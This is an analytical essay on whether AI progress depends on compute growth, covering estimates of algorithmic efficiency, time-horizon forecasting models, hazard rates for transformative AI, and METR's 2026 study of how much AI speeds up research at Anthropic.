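A trend in time horizons or benchmark scores will probably continue only if its causes keep growing. Two of the main causes are the compute developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms. These have risen together for so long that nobody has measured their separate contributions well. Compute may not be able to grow at its present pace for more than a few years, and a slowdown would show how much progress depends on that growth.

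### How fast compute is growing

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The table compares this rate with Epoch AI's estimates of other growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× |
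| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× |
| World stock of AI computing capacity, 2025 | about 3× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× |

Higher spending and better chips together explain the fivefold growth, since 3.5 times 1.5 is a little over 5. Most of the growth has come from spending.

These rates can't stay so far apart, because if OpenAI's capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, OpenAI takes a growing share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% in five. After that, their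 compute could grow hardly any faster than the supply of chips.

There is little evidence for the most recent part of the fivefold trend. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, then a year old, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Another year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Companies seldom publish these figures, so a larger run may well exist.

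### What could slow it down

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit developers would reach around 2027 on the current trend. If training time stopped growing, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers made up the difference, which they could do by using more chips at once.

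Those chips need buildings and electricity. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is then the largest, the computing power of the largest site will have grown a little over twofold a year. Developers who want fivefold growth a year will therefore have to spread training runs across several sites or use a larger share of each one.

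Construction delays are already affecting spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capital spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft still plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion this year. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

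Most of these companies can no longer pay for this from their earnings. Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion, compared with positive $24.5 billion a year earlier, and it plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that the companies kept to their spending plans even as their share prices fell.

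Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, with negative cash flow of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be about 1.6 times the spending planned for 2026, if the bank counts the same companies. With chips improving 1.5-fold a year, it would buy about 2.4 times as much computing power as in 2026. The forecast therefore implies no acceleration in chip supply.

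According to Epoch AI's dashboard, its main trends appear set to continue through 2030. Its essay on the laboratories' share of compute is more pessimistic. Once the leading companies have absorbed most of the world's supply, AI spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep up fourfold growth. According to the essay, this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. The essay's forecast is that progress would continue even without this, because companies that spend the same amount each year still add to their stock of chips, and each new generation of chips is better.

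### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Better algorithms could keep AI improving after growth in compute slows. Estimates of how much they reduce the training compute needed each year range from less than twofold to about 60-fold.

The standard figure of threefold comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models published between 2012 and 2023. They replaced model size and amount of training text in Hoffmann's loss formula with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a model from a later year counts as larger than it is and as trained on more text than it was. The growth rates that best fit the published results show how much compute the newer methods save. This approach assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year, which is false. Epoch AI's *The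 least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, accepts that this could have badly distorted the result.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and a simpler formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much ability a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods. It has enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about six, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

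The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly saving, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a 20-fold yearly saving. With fivefold growth in compute, compute accounts for slightly more than half of the yearly gain in ability under the Llama 2 value and about a third under the Llama 3.1 value. The two versions fit past progress about equally well, but they lead to different predictions of what would happen if compute stopped growing.

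### Catching up and moving ahead

The 60-fold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For different scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis measures how fast the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025.

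The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. The rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, because some trend lines pass through only a few models. The author expected a 20-fold rate for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute, so later models could easily match them with less. The author removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. They also agreed that newer models may have been trained more for the benchmarks, and that some use more compute when answering, which isn't counted in training compute.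 Both make progress look faster than it was.

More importantly for timelines, the analysis measures catch-up, or how quickly developers become able to reproduce an existing model's ability with less compute, rather than frontier progress, or how much further the best models would advance if compute stayed the same. Catch-up is often faster because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Developers of the world's most capable model can't do this because they have no stronger model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of the model it was trained on, with 3% of the training compute.

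The researcher with two job offers needs the frontier rate to judge when dangerous AI might first appear. The catch-up rate shows how long smaller developers would then take to build a similar model. Until they did, a safeguard adopted by only a few leading companies would be enough.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for better methods that would explain a threefold or tenfold yearly saving in compute, and mostly couldn't find them. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, and most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

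Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes. They found that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, increased with compute. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

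Extended to the compute of leading models in 2023, these results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for 352-fold, and following Hoffmann's advice instead of Kaplan's on model size and training text accounts for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two innovations make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more as models get bigger. The remaining improvements account for 2.6-fold.

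A developer can appear to make steady algorithmic progress just by using more compute. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of transformer every year, each time with more compute. Its methods would save more compute each year relative to an LSTM, even though they save none relative to the previous year's transformer. An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older method it uses for comparison.

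However, the largest experiment used only around 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less, so the 2023 figures rely on extrapolating the trend by four or five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would greatly change the total. The study also left out RL and didn't test changes in training data.

Data may account for much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest methods reduced it 3.7-fold. They warn that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. The newer methods may matter more at scale, because they keep very large training runs from failing.

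| Estimate | Evidence | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments with small models | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012 to 2023 | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models on a shared scale | 6× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach a given score | 16× to 60× |

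Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress gives a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. None of these estimates properly covers post-training, because companies publish so little about how much compute it uses. A timeline model that takes one of these rates as a fixed input assumes that the rate doesn't depend on compute, which a slowdown in compute growth would help to test.

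### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do if algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute. Their model has two equations. According to the first, METR's time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

C is training compute, and A is the multiplier that developers gain from better algorithms. The second describes research:

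dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute a laboratory uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows exponentially, A^β eventually grows as fast as E^λ, so this ratio settles at a constant. Algorithms then grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

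Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a laboratory splits its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Both then grow at the same rate, g, and

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon will always grow in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

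Halving an exponential growth rate of fivefold a year gives the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold a year. Halving the rate would also lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months.

The estimate of γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with no change in algorithms, would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, ten times as much training and experiment compute would eventually make the horizon nearly eight times as long, because the extra experiments would also improve the algorithms.

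The theory predicts that if γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every model family. A test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. Because the Llama models were all trained on the same text regardless of size, the test also corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute, which raised the figure to 95%.

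The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, and they point out that other theories would predict a constant γ.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. It puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. In a version of the forecast with diminishing returns to compute, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

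With METR's newer results as the starting point and a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month time horizon around May 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only longer horizons.

The faster doubling is also a problem for the theory. If the horizon always grows in proportion to compute, halving the doubling time from seven months would have required compute growth to speed up from fivefold to about 25-fold a year. None of Epoch AI's figures shows an increase close to that. METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as a cause of the recent speed-up, according to a summary by Globaia. Compute may still be necessary for progress, but the ratio that Whitfill and colleagues measured up to 2025 no longer seems to hold.

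### The assumption about research

The research equation has no term for researchers, so in this model a laboratory that gained a million AI scientists but no extra chips would not make discoveries any faster. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a software-only loop, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms without more compute. Their forecast therefore applies only until such a loop begins, if one ever does.

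If the equation also included human researchers, and OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that could do the work of researchers might multiply much faster than staff. The effect of compute on progress would then depend on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

Some algorithmic gains depend on scale, which gives some reason to doubt that progress can continue without more compute. If the best innovations show their full value only in very large models, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find them, let alone use them. Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress leans towards this view but suggests that better training data might offer a way round the limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) found no convincing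 data shortage that would stop AI progress from feeding on itself, though it predicts that such shortages will slow the process.

### What a slowdown would separate

It is hard to tell what causes progress when all the likely causes grow together. Suppose a gardener gives a plant more water and fertilizer every week, and it keeps growing faster. The gardener can't tell whether the water or the fertilizer is responsible, but may find out by holding back the water for a few weeks.

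Suppose the growth of training compute falls from fivefold to twofold a year. If this doesn't affect how fast algorithms improve, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes, the paper's average figures imply that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would still rise by about ten points a year, compared with 14 recently. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the best score would rise by about six points a year.

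After two years, the two predictions would be eight points apart, which is more than half a year of progress at the present rate. That gap should be visible, but a forecaster shouldn't react to the first disappointing model. In a test on artificial data, the method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses to detect changes of pace raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed.

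The effects of a real slowdown in compute would be hard to interpret. Companies short of chips would probably try harder to save compute, which would make algorithmic progress look less dependent on compute than it is. They might also move compute from experiments to training, which would keep their next models strong but weaken later ones. And investors might cut spending because progress had already disappointed them, in which case the slowdown in ability would have come before the slowdown in compute.

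Forecasters would learn most if companies published how much compute they use for pretraining, RL and experiments. Without those figures, if a company moved chips from pretraining to RL, the slowdown in pretraining could look like independent algorithmic progress. That may already have happened. Epoch AI wrote in an essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggested better data as the most likely reason.

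### If transformative AI has not arrived by 2030

A slowdown would also change what people should conclude from each year that passes without transformative AI. The hazard rate is the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Someone who expects compute to grow rapidly until 2030 and much more slowly afterwards might expect this rate to fall. The person who shared *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* on a forum also predicts that progress will slow between 2028 and 2031, as developers run out of data and have to build new chip factories, if AGI hasn't come by then.

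In an invented example, the hazard rate for transformative AI is 12% a year from 2027 through 2030 and 4% a year after that. The probability that it doesn't arrive in the first four years is 0.88^4, or about 60%, so the probability that it arrives by the end of 2030 is about 40%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the median wait is another 17 years, because 0.96^17 is about one half.

Someone with this forecast would give a median of 2035 today. At the end of 2030, they would give a median of 2047, even if nothing had happened that they had thought impossible. Their median would have moved 12 years later in four years without their having made a mistake.

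A ten-year theory project begun at the end of 2026 has a 47% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, that project's chance rises to 78%, and a new ten-year project begun then has a 66% chance.

How far the hazard rate falls depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute is as likely as the last to produce transformative AI. Suppose also that compute now grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and that this gives a hazard rate of 12%.

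| After 2030 | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Hazard rate | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 5× | 3× | 12% | 5 years |
| Only compute slows | 1.7× | 3× | 7% | 9 years |
| Both slow in proportion | 1.7× | 1.4× | 4% | 17 years |

Compute growth of 1.7-fold is slightly more than better chips alone would provide if companies stopped increasing their spending. Even after such a severe slowdown, the hazard rate falls to 4% only if algorithmic progress depends on compute. If it doesn't, the wait is about half as long.

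This pattern would be wrong if growth in compute didn't slow. AI companies might earn enough from their products to keep doubling the industry's spending, which is most likely if AI is already becoming powerful. The pattern would also be wrong if AI took over enough research to speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. In either case, the hazard rate could rise after 2030, and a few uneventful years would not be reassuring. A law or agreement that temporarily held back training could lower the hazard rate at first and raise it later, if developers had stockpiled chips and ideas in the meantime.

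Even a correct forecast of the slowdown could mislead if AI is by then close to being transformative. If transformative AI requires only three times the effective compute of models at the end of 2030, growth at the slowest rate in the table would reach that level in about 15 months.

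## How much AI speeds up AI research

A shortage of chips would slow AI progress much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Better algorithms would let a laboratory run more of these systems on the chips it already has, and they would find still better algorithms. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that this feedback could produce in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate. A forecaster could then be right about the growth of compute and still be wrong by years about when transformative AI arrives.

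### When progress feeds on itself

To represent research by AI, we can take Whitfill and colleagues' research equation and replace E, the compute for experiments, with A, the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × A^λ = A^(1−β+λ)

Dividing by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra AI researchers help and β is still the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up research more than the added difficulty slows it, so growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, growth slows but never stops.

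Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table sets β at 1 and assumes the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient.

| λ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | takes about 15% more time | 10 years |
| 1.0 | takes the same time | 5 years |
| 1.2 | takes about 13% less time | 2.9 years |

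When λ is 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after just under four years, so some limit missing from the formula would have to slow growth before then.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and colleagues used a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which is close enough to 1 that a small error could mean the true value is above 1. Their value also describes the benefit of extra compute for experiments, and extra AI researchers without extra compute might help much less.

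The formula applies only once AI does all the research, but AI could speed up progress a great deal before then. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its February 2026 risk report. If AI assistance lets a laboratory do four times as much research and λ is 0.8, progress immediately becomes about three times as fast (4^0.8). If AI later took over the research completely, each doubling would still take 15% longer than the one before, so a laboratory can speed up greatly without having started a self-sustaining loop.

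### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI already helps is a study METR carried out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

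METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team held this view. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

That range makes a big difference to a timeline. Suppose a forecaster thought in October 2025 that transformative AI was eight years away at the current pace. If the whole industry sped up to 1.3 times that pace and stayed there, the wait would be a little over six years. At twice the pace it would be four years, and at three times the pace, two years and eight months.

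### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimated acceleration depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for a smaller public model, Haiku 5.5, had given an acceleration of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR's November update on time horizons covers only public models, so it would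 leave out this part of the acceleration.

The newer models also help to show whether Anthropic is improving faster or made one large jump. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, and a single breakthrough adds another seven. Progress over the first year will look 1.5 times as fast as before, but if the old pace then resumes, the average over two years will be only 1.25 times the old pace. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a large improvement on its predecessor. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at that point, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. METR was more cautious, saying that a lasting change now looked more plausible than a jump.

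The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

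When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The data may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could be misleading. The public evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

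### Doubts about the baseline and the tasks

Acceleration here is the ratio of the later pace of growth to the earlier pace, so an unusually slow starting period makes it larger. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter faster than the pace calculated from those years' scores, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

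METR was also concerned that AECI consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can use such tasks directly in RL, so it would be unsurprising if models improved fastest on them.

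Other errors could make METR's estimate too low. Some growth rates may have increased again recently, and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical value. Model 2 may be an example. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored only 1.5 points above Anthropic's earlier model Mythos 5 on AECI, about a month of progress, but improved greatly on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic left out general skills that an internal research model didn't need. If developers increasingly build models just to do research, a general index will become a worse guide to AI R&D acceleration.

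### Why METR credits AI

A doubling of the pace surprised many people, including some at METR. New ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute, so METR reasoned that a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. It had figures for Anthropic's training compute in many areas and was confident that faster growth in this compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Training compute was still growing, though, and may account for much of Anthropic's progress.

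The remaining possible causes of the speed-up are AI, new staff, better methods that people would have found anyway, and luck. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much to credit to AI. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another, according to Brinsa, thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

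METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. If total progress was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, an 80% share of the increase means that AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. This estimate is subjective, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff were already using AI to some extent in the earlier period, so the speed-up would be larger compared with a laboratory that used no AI.

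The evidence on future limits is weaker still. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in its final view. Progress could also continue through those 12 months and still slow from about 2028, when OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly.

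### What Anthropic redacted

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and removed most of the best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, readers can't see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. An outside researcher would need this kind of information to estimate λ and β.

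Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a good reason to hide a training method but a weaker reason to hide how much compute new methods save each year, although competitors could infer even from that number that a certain kind of research is worth pursuing.

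METR could still say where a redaction mattered, and it kept control of its conclusions. But access to the data wouldn't have settled everything. METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

An earlier disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows how much the public can miss. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It also described an overall speed-up of more than twofold as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR concluded that the public document understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic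 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part of the study before METR reached a conclusion. This is a loss for alignment researchers because the split affects how much safety work they can do before a given level of capability arrives. If AI doubles the pace of both kinds of work, they will have half as many years but can get about as much done. If most of the AI labour and compute goes to capabilities, they will get less done.

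### A twelvefold gain at one desk

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said their most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, on average, in October. The average for Mythos 5 a few months earlier was about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual productivity differs from the company's rate of progress.

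Suppose a research project takes 55 hours of hands-on work and 45 hours of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the hands-on work 12 times as fast, that work takes less than five hours, but the whole project still takes almost 50, so it finishes only about twice as fast. Even if AI did the hands-on work instantly, the project would still take 45 hours. A researcher could start other projects while waiting, but those would compete for the same chips.

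The additional projects are also likely to be less valuable. If a researcher had time for three experiments a month and picked the most promising ones, the next 30 will mostly test ideas that seemed less promising. Some may turn out to be important, but 11 times as many experiments are unlikely to produce 11 times as many discoveries.

People also judge their own speed-up poorly. In METR's early 2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). Surveys generally report bigger gains than field experiments do. Averages can also hide a lot of disagreement. According to the forum user wunan, heavy users in an earlier Anthropic system card reported a median gain of two times and a mean of more than three, so a few very high answers had pulled the mean up. METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report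 and criticised its small sample and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

If the figure of 12 were accurate, it would make a self-sustaining loop less likely. If AI had increased the research done at Anthropic 12-fold but made progress only 1.7 times as fast, λ would be about 0.2, because 12^0.2 is about 1.7. The comparison is rough, since the polls describe a single month and METR's estimate describes a year. Still, the polls aren't good evidence of an acceleration that has yet to appear in the benchmarks.

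### Counting code and research tasks

The laboratories also publish measures of how much work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports figures for code, and the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development introduces an R&D Automation Index. The table compares these measures with the polls and METR's estimate.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | What it leaves out |
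|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | over 80% | Whether the company produces more than before |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8× | Whether the code is good or useful |
| R&D work that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | How much the work matters to progress |
| Productivity in staff polls, October 2026 | about 12× | Waiting, failed ideas and shared chips |
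| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9× | Abilities that are hard to grade |

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure the pace of research. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. Claude's share is 80% if the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, but also if the engineer writes 20 and Claude writes the other 80. Output grows fivefold in the first case and doesn't change in the second. The eightfold increase in code per engineer avoids this problem, but Anthropic itself says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

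The R&D Automation Index is more useful to forecasters. On this index, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

That extrapolation is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings and the trend covers only six months. AI will probably take over the easiest tasks first, so the second half of the work may be much harder to automate than the first. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon. So Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people still did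 most of the work that determines how good the next model is.

OpenAI uses milestones instead of an index. In September, it said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The definition of the intern doesn't include a success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of real research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so the intern is presumably unreliable on longer ones. Milestones like this also don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

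### Has the loop begun?

Anthropic already has a loop in the limited sense that AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. It is much less clear that the loop could sustain itself, which would require λ to exceed β.

METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't show whether AI research will keep accelerating, because a company moving from little use of AI to heavy use will speed up during the move whatever the values of λ and β. Once AI is doing nearly all the work, the benefit will fade if λ is too low, but the pace will keep rising if λ is high enough. Anthropic is still partway through this shift, and most of the benefit so far has come from AI assisting people.

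thezvi reads the evidence more dramatically. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, perhaps less than a year away. He also points out that METR saw stronger evidence than it could publish. That is possible. But METR had the hidden evidence too, and its stated conclusion was that there is a "significant risk" of further acceleration, with the warning that it might be missing important bottlenecks.

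METR's evidence and the faster growth in time horizons both count against the view that growth in compute limits how fast everything else can progress. But METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Compute for experiments might have grown faster, since a company can move chips from training to experiments, and the public version of the report doesn't give enough detail to rule that out.

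### Measurements that would settle more

METR could learn a lot by repeating its study at Anthropic. If AI did all the research and algorithmic efficiency doubled three times in a year, then with β at 1 and λ at 1.2, algorithms would be improving about 1.5 times as fast at the end of the year as at the beginning. With λ at 0.8, they would be improving about a third more slowly. These predictions differ by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the gap between the ends of METR's confidence interval but less than the gap between 1.1 and 2.9, the range METR got by changing its assumptions. METR would therefore need to fix those assumptions before a second study. While people still do much of the research, it would also have to record how much work had passed to AI since the first study.

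Studies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help separate AI's effect from other causes. If laboratories sped up in the order in which they began to rely on AI, that would support METR's attribution. If they all sped up at once, a new training method that spread through the industry would be a more likely explanation. The studies would have to treat release dates consistently, because a company that releases models more often can appear to improve faster. Epoch AI prepared the data for its own acceleration test in four ways to check for problems like this. One way draws a straight line between successive record-setting models instead of treating each release as a sudden step.

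Experiments could measure AI's effect on research speed more directly. METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. By February 2026, it considered the method unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study, so the true speed-up was probably larger than measured (METR, 2026). Managers at an AI laboratory could avoid this problem by randomly assigning whole teams to use either the newest model or one from six months earlier. They could then compare how much compute each team's discoveries saved on a standard training run.

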